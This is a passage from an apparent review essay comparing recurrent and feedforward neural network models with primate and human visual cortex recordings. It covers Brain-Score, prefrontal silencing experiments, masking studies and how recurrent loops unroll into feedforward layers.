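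An automated search then trained thousands of variants with different gates and long-range feedback connections. More than 80 per cent of the initial, randomly chosen variants learned nothing or became unstable. A few of the possible feedback connections improved accuracy, but most reduced it. The network the researchers took from the middle of the search's results had 15.5 million weights and named 72.9 per cent of test photographs correctly. ResNet-34, a feedforward network with nearly twice as many layers and 21.8 million weights, reached 73.1 per cent.

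These engineering results bear on the brain in one respect. Cortex has only a handful of visual areas between the eye and IT, and a recurrent network can match a much deeper one without needing dozens of layers.

### Fitting neurons in 10 ms steps

Nayebi and colleagues then compared their recurrent model with recordings from V4 and IT in macaques that saw each picture for 100 ms. They fitted one set of regression weights for each recording site and used it for every 10 ms bin, whereas Kar et al. had fitted new weights for each bin. With fixed weights, any rise or fall in the prediction has to come from the network's own activity.

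The recurrent model did as well as its feedforward counterpart or better in almost every bin, but its advantage was significant only at times when the feedforward network had no response to the picture. The feedforward network's activity switches on and off with its input. For example, when a picture is shown for 100 ms, the network's eighth layer responds from about 80 to 180 ms after the picture appears, then returns to its output for a grey screen while IT neurons are still firing. The recurrent model's activity outlasts the picture, so it can predict some of the neurons' later activity. Nayebi and colleagues concluded that early activity in V4 and IT is, on average, mostly feedforward.

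Lingering activity need not involve connections between neurons. To check this, the researchers built a "time decay" model in which each unit keeps a fixed fraction of its previous activity:

new activity = input from other layers + τ × previous activity

With τ at 0.5, an activity of 1.0 falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over three steps once the input stops. Slow changes inside single neurons could have a similar effect. The model with this kind of decay named objects no better than the feedforward network, and it fitted the late responses of V4 and posterior IT less well than the recurrent model did. The researchers did not report a similarly poor late fit for central and anterior IT, where lingering activity may be enough to explain the late responses.

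*Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) extended the work and added two tests that weaken the case for recurrence. In the first, the feedforward network received a picture that never disappeared, so its output stayed constant. It then predicted the late responses slightly better than the best recurrent models did, but the early ones worse. A feedforward network can therefore match recurrent models on late responses if its output stays constant instead of dropping to zero when the picture disappears.

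The second test fitted separate regression weights for each time bin, as Kar et al. had done. Explained variance fell from the 130–140 ms bin to the 200–210 ms bin for two fairly shallow feedforward networks and for the much deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. It fell by a similar amount for the recurrent model.

Recurrence was the obvious candidate for what feedforward networks lacked late in the response. If a recurrent network has the same decline under the same kind of test, the decline does not show what feedforward networks are missing. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that late activity may include signals peculiar to each animal and unrelated to recognising objects. No model trained only on recognition could predict those signals.

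To test this idea, the researchers used one monkey's IT neurons to predict another's. The feedforward network predicted both early and late responses about as well as the other monkey's neurons did. But an electrode array samples only a tiny part of IT, and such a small sample may predict poorly however much the two brains have in common, so matching it is less striking than matching a good standard would be. The researchers themselves call for recordings from many more animals.

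### Predicting which images take longer

Recurrent networks can also be tested on solution times. Kar et al. had measured when the object in each picture could first be read from IT, and a classifier that reads a network's state at every step gives a corresponding time for the network. Nayebi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of times, using the pictures that both the network and IT solved. They did not fit the network's features to neurons for this comparison.

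The study also included feedforward networks by spreading their layers over 70 to 260 ms and treating each layer as a moment in time. An image that only a deep layer could solve therefore counted as solved late. Average correlations ranged from about 0.04 to 0.24 across the models. The best recurrent networks did better than ResNet-152, while the time-decay model improved little on the feedforward network it was built from. This is better evidence for interactions between units than the regression results, although even the best correlation leaves most of the variation between images unexplained.

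The correlations also depended on how a network turned its activity into an answer during training. Networks with the same loops matched IT less well if they answered at the last step than if they answered when their confidence peaked or crossed a threshold. In a brain, the areas that read IT activity would determine when to answer, so a mismatch in solution times could come from the readout rather than the visual areas.

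Nayebi and colleagues found a smaller gap between feedforward and recurrent networks in another comparison. They fitted regression weights from a network's features to IT responses at each time point, then measured solution times from the fitted responses. Some shallow feedforward networks now matched IT about as well as good recurrent ones did. The regression took the time course from the neural data, so the feedforward networks did not produce the timing themselves. But the result indicates that a simple combination of fixed features, with weights that change over time, can imitate much of what recurrent connections contribute.

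The researchers propose that recurrence lets a brain of limited size do the work of a deeper one. Among the deeper models, those that recognised objects accurately with few units tended to match solution times best. The number of units, which is roughly comparable to the number of neurons, was more closely related to accuracy than the number of weights, which is closer to the number of synapses. The recurrent model from the search had about 1.3 million units and ResNet-34 about 1.6 million. This explanation fits poorly with Lamme's division of labour, because it gives recurrence a role in ordinary object recognition, while Lamme assigns categorisation to the feedforward sweep.

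### CORnet-S and its Brain-Score

CORnet-S is a better-known and simpler recurrent model from the same family as the CORnet that Kar et al. tested, and its loops also stay within individual stages. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, made the first of its four stages, V1, purely feedforward. V2 and IT process their input twice and V4 four times, with each later pass taking only the previous pass's output as its input. The model therefore resembles a deep feedforward network in which some successive layers share weights.

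CORnet-S is 15 layers deep and correctly classified 73.1 per cent of ImageNet test photographs. It also had the highest Brain-Score at the time, 0.471, which was the mean of four scores: the fit to V4, the fit to IT, agreement with human choices, and the correlation with IT's solution times. CORnet-S scored 0.25 on solution times, while every feedforward network received 0 because its output does not change over time. A feedforward network that equalled CORnet-S on the other three measures would have had a Brain-Score of about 0.41. Kubilius and colleagues note that CORnet-S was still one of the top models without the timing score.

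Feedforward networks scored zero because of a scoring rule, since Nayebi and colleagues later used the networks' layers to give them solution times. The 0.25 result also depends on coarse timing. The IT stage of CORnet-S has only two states, and the researchers assigned one to the first 150 ms and the other to everything after. The model could separate images solved earlier from those solved later, but it could hardly reproduce a response that developed over tens of milliseconds.

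Kubilius and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time and measured the effect on the V4, IT and behavioural scores. Having at least a few passes in each stage mattered most, and further passes brought no improvement. They warn that they trained every variant with the same settings, which may have suited some designs better than others. They had also tried hundreds of architectures before settling on this one, and they stopped training when its Brain-Score was highest, although its accuracy later rose to 74.4 per cent. Repeated selection on a benchmark can raise a model's score without making it more like a brain in other respects.

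### Human recordings and rivals of equal size

Unlike CORnet-S and the networks from the search, which did not learn from neural data, the networks in Kietzmann and colleagues' study learned to reproduce human brain activity. The aim was to find out what each architecture can do.

Fifteen people looked at 92 pictures of faces, bodies, animals and objects for 500 ms each while researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG). The researchers used each person's brain scan to estimate the activity in three large regions: early visual cortex (V1 to V3), an intermediate region, and a high-level region that includes the human counterpart of IT. They then used representational similarity analysis to measure how much each region's responses to every pair of pictures differed at each moment.

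Some changes ran backwards through the visual areas. The division between living and non-living things appeared in the high-level region at about 140 ms, peaked at 160 ms and had vanished by 200 ms. It then appeared in the intermediate region at about 220 ms and peaked there at 260 ms. A single feedforward wave should produce the opposite order. Past activity in higher regions also helped predict activity in lower ones. For the intermediate region and early visual cortex, this effect peaked just after 110 ms.

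The researchers trained six-layer networks on 141,000 other pictures from the same kinds of category. One objective was to name the category, and another was to match the changing distances in the MEG data, with a different layer assigned to each region. They tested the networks with the original 92 pictures and MEG sessions held back from training.

A plain feedforward network would have failed automatically because its activity does not change over time. The researchers therefore gave each unit in the two comparison networks a connection to itself, which let its activity build up. They enlarged these networks' filters to compensate for the recurrent network's extra connections, giving one 3.0 million weights and the other 4.3 million, compared with 4.0 million for the recurrent network.

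The simplest comparison used the average distance between pictures, which rises and falls as the response unfolds. The correlations between the networks' curves and the brain's were:

| Region | Feedforward with build-up | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate region | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| High-level region | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The recurrent network also better matched the detailed pattern of distances in all three regions and better predicted functional MRI data from the same people. It classified 73.9 per cent of test pictures correctly, against about 64 per cent for the models it was compared with.

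Size does not explain these differences, since one comparison network was slightly larger than the recurrent network. Some of them might arise because the comparison networks' self-connections could not be negative, so a unit's activity could build up under steady input but not then decline. Real neurons respond less as steady input continues, so a feedforward network whose units did the same would have been a stronger comparison, particularly for a curve that rises and falls.

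In the last part of the study, the researchers switched off a growing share of the trained network's lateral or feedback connections. This was called "virtual cooling", after experiments that silence a piece of cortex by cooling it. Both kinds of connection mattered for naming objects and for matching the MEG data. Naming suffered most when connections in the lower layers were removed, and feedback into the layer that stood for early visual cortex had a strong effect. The match to higher regions depended less on feedback. Virtual cooling shows what this particular network relies on after training, but a brain could produce the same changing distances with a different mix of lateral and feedback connections.

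### Partly hidden objects

Both Nayebi papers trained recurrent models on general object recognition and assumed no special purpose for recurrence. An older proposal is that recurrence fills in the hidden parts of an object when something blocks the view. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*. People could recognise objects with less than 15 per cent of the picture visible, but a mask shown soon afterwards largely prevented this. In recordings from electrodes inside patients' brains, selective responses came later for partly visible objects than for whole ones.

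Feedforward networks did poorly on the same pictures. The researchers then connected the units in a late layer of such a network to one another, so that their activity could settle towards the pattern for a whole object. Recognition improved, and the model predicted which heavily hidden objects people would find hard to recognize. Because these connections were lateral, the result supports recurrence but not feedback to earlier areas.

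Masks prevent completion in this study, and they also abolish the figure-ground signal, so the study seems to support Lamme. But participants were naming objects, and a mask that prevents this might interrupt recognition, seeing or both.

### Tests with moving pictures

These studies all used still pictures. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer and colleagues recorded from 131 IT sites in two monkeys that passively watched short clips of moving objects. They compared the responses with feedforward networks that processed each frame separately, recurrent networks, and video networks trained to recognise actions or track objects across frames.

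*Dynamic Object Processing in Macaque IT Cortex* (Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar, 2025), an earlier report on what appear to be the same recordings, found that frame-by-frame models explained about 51 per cent of the variance at 70 to 170 ms and about 19 per cent at 470 to 570 ms. The late activity still carried information about the object, since at about 500 ms a decoder could pick the right one from ten options 58 per cent of the time.

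The recurrent networks in the 2026 comparison did no better than the feedforward ones. Video networks gave a modest but reliable improvement in the late window (480 to 570 ms). The improvement came from a subset of neurons that static networks predicted better early in the response and video networks predicted better later.

Dunnhofer and colleagues then tested what the video networks had learned. They trained decoders to read an object's direction of motion from natural clips, then tested them on clips in which random pixels moved exactly as the object had, so that no single frame showed a visible object. Decoders based on IT activity still worked, while those based on any class of network fell to chance. In their review, Dunnhofer and colleagues illustrate this failure with SAM 2, a network that tracks and outlines objects in video. It did well on natural clips but failed when shape and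 texture were removed.

Even though the decoders performed at chance on the pixel clips, a network might still represent motion there in a different format, since the decoders were never retrained on those clips. Unlike IT, the networks lack a representation of motion that stays the same when an object's appearance changes.

The pixel clips are closer to Lamme's examples than object naming is, because to see a shape in them, a viewer has to group the pixels that move together and separate them from the rest. But the decoders were only used to identify a direction, which could be done from local motion signals without grouping, and the monkeys did not report what they saw.

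### Why the 2019 and 2026 results differ

Videos are a much harder test of recurrence than still pictures. A feedforward network has no time course of its own when given a still picture, so almost any recurrent network that keeps responding will have an advantage. The changing frames of a video give the feedforward network a time course too, so loops have to add something beyond what the input already provides. The 2021 results are consistent with this, since the recurrent model lost its advantage even for still pictures once the regression could adjust its weights at every moment.

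The time windows hardly overlap either. The late windows for still pictures began at 140 to 180 ms, depending on the area, and the MEG comparison ended at 300 ms. The late window for the videos started at 480 ms. The 2026 paper gives the clip length as 300 ms, which matches 18 frames at 60 per second, but the 2025 report gives it as 500 ms. If the clips lasted 300 ms, the screen had been empty for 180 ms when the late window began, and IT activity might reflect short-term memory or a response to the object's disappearance. If they lasted 500 ms, IT was still responding to moving objects. A network designed to model responses to moving objects could easily fail to model activity after the objects disappear.

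The kind of recurrence may matter as well. Dunnhofer and colleagues conclude from the video results that shallow recurrence is not enough. This does not rule out networks like the one trained on MEG data, which had feedback between layers and learned its timing from those data. None of these models includes the areas outside the ventral stream that send signals to IT.

In a January 2026 review, Dunnhofer and colleagues use this gap to guide the design of new models. They call for loops that connect the ventral stream with motion areas and prefrontal cortex, and for separate excitatory and inhibitory units. In cortex, inhibitory cells differ from excitatory ones in their timing and connections, while a unit in a standard network can excite some of its targets and inhibit others. Existing networks also tend to match excitatory neurons better than inhibitory ones. The researchers warn that adding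 recurrence without realistic delays or interactions between areas may make models only marginally more like the brain.

### What a better fit can reveal about mechanism

A recurrent network that predicts late responses well usually differs from the model it is compared with in more than its recurrent connections, including in how it was trained. The network that closely matched human MEG was trained on MEG data, so its success shows that a recurrent architecture can produce those dynamics, but not that training on a visual task would produce them. Training on moving scenes improved the video networks' fit to late responses, whereas recurrence without that training did not. Jozwik and colleagues found that nameable parts and categories explain some of the human response as it changes over time, which is another reason to suspect that feedforward models lack some features as well as recurrence.

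The most informative comparisons change one factor and keep the rest nearly constant. Recognition was worse when the same network, with the same number of weights, ran for fewer steps. The time-decay model, which controls for activity that merely lingers, predicted solution times less well than networks whose units interact. These results make interactions between units a plausible cause of IT's late solutions. They do not distinguish lateral connections from feedback between areas, because many of the successful models had both, and CORnet-S was also successful without feedback or a continuing input.

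The methods of comparison could also become stricter. A regression with new weights at every moment can mask errors in a network's timing, while one with fixed weights gives a lower score to a network that has no timing at all. The review recommends newer methods that compare whole trajectories of activity. The two phases that Anthes and colleagues found between V4 and IT are a specific target for models. Predictions from each phase had a distinct match to IT's activity, at 56 to 96 ms for the first phase and 106 to 152 ms for the second. A recurrent model with separate V4 and IT stages should reproduce this shift between phases without being trained on it.

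A model that accurately predicts later responses may not use the same recurrent connections as the brain, since different circuits can generate the same activity. However, virtual cooling, which switches off selected connections in a model, can produce predictions to test in a brain. If the network trained on MEG data is right, blocking feedback into early visual cortex should disrupt recognition and later activity in that region, while affecting higher regions less.

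## Experiments that disrupt feedback and compare the result with networks

Virtual cooling shows which connections a trained model relies on, but testing the brain requires disturbing its own recurrent signals. If those signals make late IT activity differ from a feedforward network's, weakening them should make the two more similar. Researchers have tried this in monkeys with a drug and in humans with visual masking.

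### Silencing part of prefrontal cortex

The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC), a region on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, exchanges signals with IT. In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) tested whether this loop helps produce the late solutions that Kar et al. (2019) found in IT.

In the preprint of the study, Kar and DiCarlo (2020) report injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons by acting on receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. The drug affected about 0.4 cubic centimetres of vlPFC in one hemisphere of each of two monkeys. They recorded from 153 sites in IT on the same side. The monkeys did the same ten-object task as before, with the same pictures, on alternating days with and without the drug.

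The main comparison was between 208 images that IT normally solves early, at 90 to 120 ms, and 234 that it solves late, at 150 to 180 ms. Monkeys in the earlier study had recognised both groups with similar accuracy. Silencing vlPFC should impair recognition of both groups equally if it merely keeps the visual system alert, but should impair recognition of the late-solved images more if it is part of the loop that solves difficult images.

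Silencing vlPFC had no significant effect on average firing in IT between 90 and 120 ms, but reduced it by about 32 per cent between 150 and 180 ms. The drop began at around 140 ms, which is about when neurons at the injection sites normally start responding to a picture. The changes in accuracy were much smaller:

| Change after silencing vlPFC | Early-solved images | Late-solved images |
|---|---|---|
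| Accuracy of reading the object from IT at its usual solution time | 0.2% (no clear change) | −2.0% |
| Monkeys' accuracy in the task | −4.8% | −7.4% |

Both differences between early- and late-solved images were statistically significant. The monkeys also took about 46 ms longer to respond, and the delay was greater for late-solved images.

The 2 per cent loss in IT might not be entirely due to lost information. Kar and DiCarlo trained their decoders only on responses from drug-free days, then tested them on responses from days with and without the drug. If silencing vlPFC changed the pattern that represents a bear without making it less distinct, these decoders would still do worse.

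The monkeys always received muscimol on the second day of a pair, so fatigue or reduced thirst could have caused some of the deficit. To address this, the researchers compared objects on the two sides of the visual field. Each hemisphere mainly processes the opposite side, whereas the effect of poor motivation should not depend on where the object is. In one monkey, silencing vlPFC reduced accuracy on late-solved images by 4.8 percentage points more than on early-solved ones when the object was on the side opposite the injection, and by 2 points more when it was on the same side. In the other monkey, the extra loss was 3.3 points on the opposite side and absent on the same side.

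The monkeys recognised the early-solved images nearly 5 per cent less accurately, although the objects in them were as easy to read from IT as before. Some of the impairment must therefore have arisen outside the recorded IT activity, perhaps because vlPFC also helps to turn IT's signals into a choice. Kar and DiCarlo suspect that vlPFC both contributes to the decision and sends the results of its own processing back to IT.

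### A closer match to feedforward networks

Kar and DiCarlo then compared the altered IT activity with networks, using 683 pictures that the monkeys watched without doing a task. AlexNet explained 22.0 per cent of the variance in IT between 150 and 180 ms when vlPFC was active, and 28.3 per cent when it was silenced. The fit to the early response did not change significantly, and several other feedforward networks gave the same result. Silencing vlPFC also made the ranking of the images in the late response more like that in the early response.

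This is the most direct evidence that recurrence causes part of the late mismatch. Disrupting a known feedback route to IT improved the fit, with the network and images unchanged. A uniform drop in firing could not have caused this improvement, because the regression can rescale the network's features to match any overall level of activity.

Noise correction is a more plausible source of error. Weaker responses are often less repeatable, and the score divides by repeatability, so a slight overcorrection would raise the score on drug days. Overcorrection is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the way IT ranked the images also changed, though that measure is corrected for noise too.

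The improvement was also only partial. In the 2019 study, AlexNet explained about 44 per cent of the early response. If that figure roughly holds for these recordings, silencing vlPFC closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the early and late fits. The rest of the gap could come from other loops, from features that AlexNet lacks, or from the prefrontal cortex that was still working. The injection reached only part of the region in one hemisphere, and prefrontal signals from either hemisphere can reach IT on both sides.

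Silencing vlPFC also made the monkeys' behaviour more like the networks'. The correlation between image difficulty for monkeys and for networks rose from 0.43 to 0.56. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because late-solved images tend to be the ones that feedforward networks get wrong. Anything that makes monkeys worse at these images will therefore also make their errors more like a network's.

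### Recordings from IT and prefrontal cortex

Even with this evidence, vlPFC might mostly receive finished results from IT. Wehrheim and Kar (2026) reported a test of this idea in a conference abstract from May, *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout of the Ventral Stream*. They recorded from 437 neurons in IT and 234 in vlPFC while two macaques recognised objects in 1,320 images.

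Activity in vlPFC predicted the monkeys' choices no better than IT activity did. If vlPFC simply read out IT, it should have predicted them better, because it is closer to the decision. Activity in vlPFC explained about 10 per cent of IT responses, and much more for images whose objects became decodable from IT after 180 ms. When the researchers subtracted the part of the IT response that vlPFC could predict, the objects became harder to decode from what remained, especially for those images.

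Wehrheim and Kar conclude that vlPFC supplies information that feedforward processing in IT does not. The subtraction alone cannot establish this. If vlPFC received a perfect copy of IT's signal for "bear" and sent nothing back, its activity would still predict that signal, and subtracting the prediction would still make bears harder to detect. A third area that sends signals to both regions would have the same effect. The larger overlap for late-solved images fits feedback from vlPFC to IT better, but the silencing experiment is still needed to support that direction.

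### A prefrontal loop in recurrent processing theory and workspace theory

Lamme and Dehaene disagree about whether seeing requires frontal cortex, but both distinguish local recurrence from top-down frontal and parietal signals, as the 2014 review *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* points out. The vlPFC results make that distinction harder to apply to IT, because activity in IT already depends partly on vlPFC by 150 ms.

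A workspace theorist could take this as support, because the theory holds that prefrontal cortex helps to amplify and maintain what visual areas represent, and the visual code got worse when part of prefrontal cortex was silent. The loop between prefrontal and visual areas seems to matter most when the first wave of activity does not clearly identify the object. People may use similar loops. *Spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object recognition under uncertainty in humans* (2023) describes growing evidence that ventral visual and frontoparietal areas exchange signals when clutter, shading or an obstacle makes an object hard to recognise.

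The timing fits this interpretation poorly, however. Workspace theorists associate consciousness with "ignition", a sudden and widespread rise in activity. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, a plan for experiments that pit the theory against a rival, puts ignition later than 250 ms after a stimulus. The theory predicts little or no difference between seen and unseen stimuli before then, because in both cases the feedforward sweep has reached the front of the brain and local loops are active. The effect on IT starts at 140 ms, within this earlier period. Ignition might come earlier in monkeys, whose brains are smaller and respond sooner, but nothing in the silencing experiment looked like a sudden switch from one state to another.

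Lamme's defenders can also reasonably reply that the monkeys were naming objects, which he does not treat as a test of conscious seeing, and that they still named most of them after the injection. Most of the late response also remained, as did most of its mismatch with AlexNet, so loops inside visual cortex could account for much of it. Prefrontal cortex might also support visual loops without being part of what makes their activity conscious. On this view, the monkeys still saw the pictures but became worse at working out what some of them showed.

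That reply does not make Lamme's latest timings fit the evidence. He says the feedforward sweep reaches frontal areas at about 200 ms, but by then vlPFC has been influencing IT for about 60 ms. His faster figures from 2006 fit much better.

The loop also makes it harder to separate his third stage, in which visual areas exchange signals, from his fourth, in which frontal areas join in and the person can report what they see. The monkeys in the network comparison only watched the pictures, so the loop can start without a decision, and DiCarlo told MIT News in 2020 that prefrontal circuits boost recognition "automatically". If the fourth stage means any exchange with frontal cortex, it starts before 150 ms and needs no task. If it means access for report, there must also be frontal loops that do not provide that access, and the theory does not clearly assign them to a stage.

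The figure-ground signal in V1 would be a more useful test than asking the monkeys whether they saw the picture. Both theories predict fewer reports of seeing when frontal cortex is silenced, Lamme's because the animal can report less and the other because it sees less. Lamme treats the figure-ground signal as a sign of seeing, and Kar and DiCarlo found little evidence in the anatomical literature of direct connections from these parts of prefrontal cortex to V1, V2 or V4. His theory therefore gives some reason to expect the signal to survive when vlPFC is silenced. If it vanished, that would be strong evidence against the idea that visual cortex can produce conscious vision by itself.

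A feedforward network lacks both local loops and loops through prefrontal cortex, so on either theory it lacks something that conscious vision needs. But its failure to predict late IT activity does not show which missing loop is responsible. A recurrent model of the ventral stream alone could have every loop that Lamme considers necessary and still predict late IT responses badly because it has no prefrontal cortex.

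### Masked objects and networks of five depths

Researchers cannot inject drugs into human cortex to study object recognition, but they can use masking. *A Critical Test of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks' Ability to Capture Recurrent Processing* (Loke, Seijdel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with EEG recordings from 62 people as they categorised masked and unmasked objects. Few studies link the awareness experiments and the network comparisons so closely, because the same people saw the same pictures with and without a mask.

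The preprint by Loke and colleagues describes the full set-up. They cut out 120 objects (birds, cats, fire hydrants, frisbees and suitcases) and pasted each onto a plain grey background and three patterned ones of increasing complexity. Every picture appeared twice, once followed by half a second of changing masks and once by a blank screen. Participants chose one of the five categories. The researchers analysed data from 59 participants.

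Loke and colleagues used residual networks, or ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, so that a stack of blocks can approximate repeated passes through a loop. They trained ten networks at each of five depths (4, 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers), starting from different random weights, and treated greater depth as a stand-in for more recurrent processing. If the mask removes recurrence, deep networks should match the brain better than shallow ones on unmasked trials but not on masked ones.

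Behaviour followed this pattern. Without a mask, people were nearly perfect on every background, like the 34-layer network. With a mask, they did worse as the background became more complex, somewhat like the 10-layer network.

For the EEG, the researchers used representational similarity analysis, with a regression to weight each layer's contribution. They averaged the trials for each combination of category and background, which gave 20 conditions and 190 pairwise distances. The fit to masked and unmasked trials began to differ at about 98 ms for the 18-layer network and between 102 and 122 ms for the other networks. The difference peaked at about 200 ms and was larger for the three deeper networks.

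Loke and colleagues infer that EEG activity is purely feedforward until about 98 ms, but their statistical tests began at 90 ms, so the evidence for a purely feedforward period covers only a few milliseconds. The deeper networks already fitted better than the two shallow ones at 90 ms, with or without a mask. Either recurrence had begun by then, or depth improved the fit for some other reason.

The results at 200 ms are also more mixed than the abstract suggests. In the abstract, Loke and colleagues write that the deeper networks' explained variance rose only on unmasked trials. According to the detailed results, the deeper networks also did better than the shallow ones on masked trials, from about 90 to 122 ms and again from about 174 to 237 ms. The mask removed their advantage only between these two periods. The researchers accept that the results only partly met their expectations.

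The advantage also did not come from the extra layers. The 34-layer network reached its best fit with its first nine layers, and the 10-layer network with its first five. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that later layers do the work of later passes through a loop, because those layers should then help to explain later activity. Perhaps training a deeper network gives it better early layers. Even the best network remained far below the noise ceiling. Loke and colleagues attribute this gap to kinds of recurrence that ResNets do not imitate, such as inhibition.

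### Why masking and silencing moved the fit in opposite directions

Silencing vlPFC made IT activity more similar to that of a feedforward network, but masking made human EEG activity less similar. If both methods removed recurrent activity and left the first wave intact, they should have changed the similarity in the same direction.

Noise is probably part of the explanation. Kar and DiCarlo corrected their scores for the repeatability of the responses, while Loke and colleagues compared uncorrected scores between masked and unmasked trials. A mask produces a strong EEG response that overlaps with the response to the object. This makes the differences between objects harder to measure, so any model would fit masked trials worse. Even the 4-layer network fitted unmasked trials better from about 122 ms, although it has very few layers with which to imitate a loop.

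Noise could also explain why the deeper networks lost more. Suppose one network explains 20 per cent of the variance without a mask and another explains 10 per cent. If extra noise halves both scores, the first falls by 10 percentage points and the second by only 5. Dividing each score by the noise ceiling for its own condition would make the comparison fairer.

In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) dealt with part of this problem by using a mask on every trial. The mask followed the picture after either 17 ms or 600 ms, so the overall stimulation was the same and only the early mask should have interrupted recurrence. They recorded EEG from 31 people and functional MRI from 27 while participants viewed pictures of 24 everyday objects.

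A decoder trained on one mask timing and tested on the other did much worse from 120 ms onwards than one trained and tested on the same timing, with the largest gap at about 200 ms. The mask had therefore changed the pattern that represented each object as well as weakening it, though the response to the mask itself still occurred at different times in the two conditions.

Xie and colleagues compared brain activity with the layers of AlexNet, using early layers to represent simple features and later layers to represent complex ones. Under the early mask, activity in the lateral occipital complex, an object-selective region of the human ventral stream, mainly resembled AlexNet's middle layers. The resemblance shifted towards the later layers when the mask came late.

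This result complicates the argument that feedforward networks match the feedforward sweep. AlexNet has no recurrent connections, yet its higher layers matched this region better when recurrence in the brain was intact. This result and the second phase that Anthes and colleagues found between V4 and IT both suggest that some of the brain activity a feedforward network resembles depends on recurrence. Functional MRI adds up activity over seconds, so the result is compatible with the network fitting the late part of the response poorly. But a network's resemblance to a visual area cannot by itself show that the area's activity was feedforward, or unconscious.

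### Networks compared with seen and unseen pictures

Neither masking study shows what people experienced. Loke and colleagues measured categorisation and do not describe any visibility ratings, so their participants may have guessed some objects correctly without seeing them. In Xie and colleagues' EEG sessions, participants still chose the correct object from two options about 79 per cent of the time with the early mask, compared with about 88 per cent with the late mask. They presumably saw many of the objects even though the early mask was meant to disrupt recurrent processing.

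Mei and Soto (2025), in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, separated trials by what people said they saw. Seven people each completed 1,728 trials in an MRI scanner over six days. In each trial, a picture of a living or non-living thing appeared briefly between bursts of visual noise. Participants said which kind it was and whether they had experienced nothing, caught a glimpse or seen it clearly. The researchers fitted a model based on ResNet-50 to one person's brain responses and tested it on another's, separately for seen and unseen pictures.

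The network predicted ventral stream responses in both cases. It still did so when Mei and Soto applied a stricter test than people's denials, including only the four people who did no better than chance at telling living from non-living things on trials where they reported no experience.

This is the most direct support for the idea that a network can resemble unconscious visual processing. But the network also predicted responses to seen pictures, so the result doesn't show that the resemblance is limited to unconscious processing. The method cannot separate the first 100 ms from what follows, so the match for seen pictures might come from the feedforward sweep, later activity or both. A direct comparison of the fits for seen and unseen pictures would also be hard to interpret, because clearly seen pictures stayed on the screen for 47 ms on average and unseen ones for only 25 ms. The 42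 pairings of participants used in the analysis came from only seven people.

The network also predicted frontal and parietal responses to unseen pictures. Mei and Soto take this as evidence against the workspace view that frontal cortex makes information conscious by broadcasting it. They suggest that frontal cortex may instead represent the brain's own perceptual states, as higher-order theories propose. A workspace theorist could answer that the feedforward sweep reaches frontal areas without igniting them. Either way, frontal cortex can contain information about an object when a person reports seeing nothing, so vlPFC's involvement in a loop with IT does not by itself indicate that the monkey was conscious of the picture.

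A sharper test would combine these designs by showing each picture for the same length of time, asking what the person saw, and scoring the same network in successive time windows, with a noise correction for each window. If the first wave is unconscious and feedforward networks mainly match that wave, the early fit should be about the same whether or not people see the picture. Later, the fit should fall for seen pictures as recurrent signals reshape the response, while any remaining response to unseen pictures should stay closer to the network, as IT activity did when vlPFC was silenced.

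## Whether a feedforward network can stand in for a recurrent one

Kar et al., Loke and colleagues, and others who have compared brains with networks treat extra layers as a substitute for loops. This substitution has a sound mathematical basis, because any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps has a feedforward copy with the same output. Some researchers have used the same fact to argue that recurrent processing theory is either false or impossible to test.

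### Unrolling a single unit

The smallest recurrent network is one unit whose output feeds back into it. Suppose that at each step the unit adds half of its previous activity to its input and sets any negative total to zero:

h(t) = max(0, x + 0.5 × h(t − 1))

Here h(t) is the unit's activity at step t, and x is the input. If x stays at 2 and the activity starts at 0, the activity is 2 at step 1. At step 2 the unit adds half of its previous activity to the input, which gives 2 + 1 = 3, and at step 3 the same rule gives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

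To unroll this network, a designer replaces its one unit with three, arranged in layers. Layer 1 receives only the input and gives 2. Layer 2 receives the same input plus half of layer 1's output and gives 3. Layer 3 receives the input plus half of layer 2's output and gives 3.5. Signals now run only forwards, although the input needs a direct connection to every layer. Each link between layers has a weight of 0.5 because it is a copy of the original loop.

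The feedforward copy matches the recurrent network for any steady input, but only for three steps. The recurrent network can keep running, giving 3.75 at step 4 and then approaching 4, while the copy needs another layer for each further step.

The two networks also respond differently to damage:

| Network | Successive outputs |
|---|---|
| Recurrent unit, intact | 2, 3, 3.5 |
| Recurrent unit, loop removed | 2, 2, 2 |
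| Unrolled copy, intact | 2, 3, 3.5 |
| Unrolled copy, link between layers 1 and 2 cut | 2, 2, 3 |
| Unrolled copy, both links cut | 2, 2, 2 |

The recurrent unit uses its loop connection twice, so removing it affects every later step, whereas the copy uses two connections once each, so cutting one leaves the other working. Blocking the loop only between steps 1 and 2 would also produce 2, 2, 3 in the recurrent unit. The networks therefore carry out the same operations but differ in the effect of lasting damage to one connection. In a brain, a drug that silences a region for a whole session resembles removing the loop, while a single magnetic pulse is closer to cutting one of the copy's connections.

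A feedforward network can also give the same final answer as a recurrent one without copying its steps. For any steady input x, a single unit that computes max(0, 1.75x) gives the value that the recurrent unit reaches at step 3. With an input of 2, it gives 3.5 without producing the recurrent unit's earlier values of 2 and 3.

### Residual networks as unrolled loops

The feedforward networks that look most like unrolled loops are residual networks (ResNets). Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, write the output of each block of layers as

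h(t) = K(h(t − 1)) + h(t − 1)

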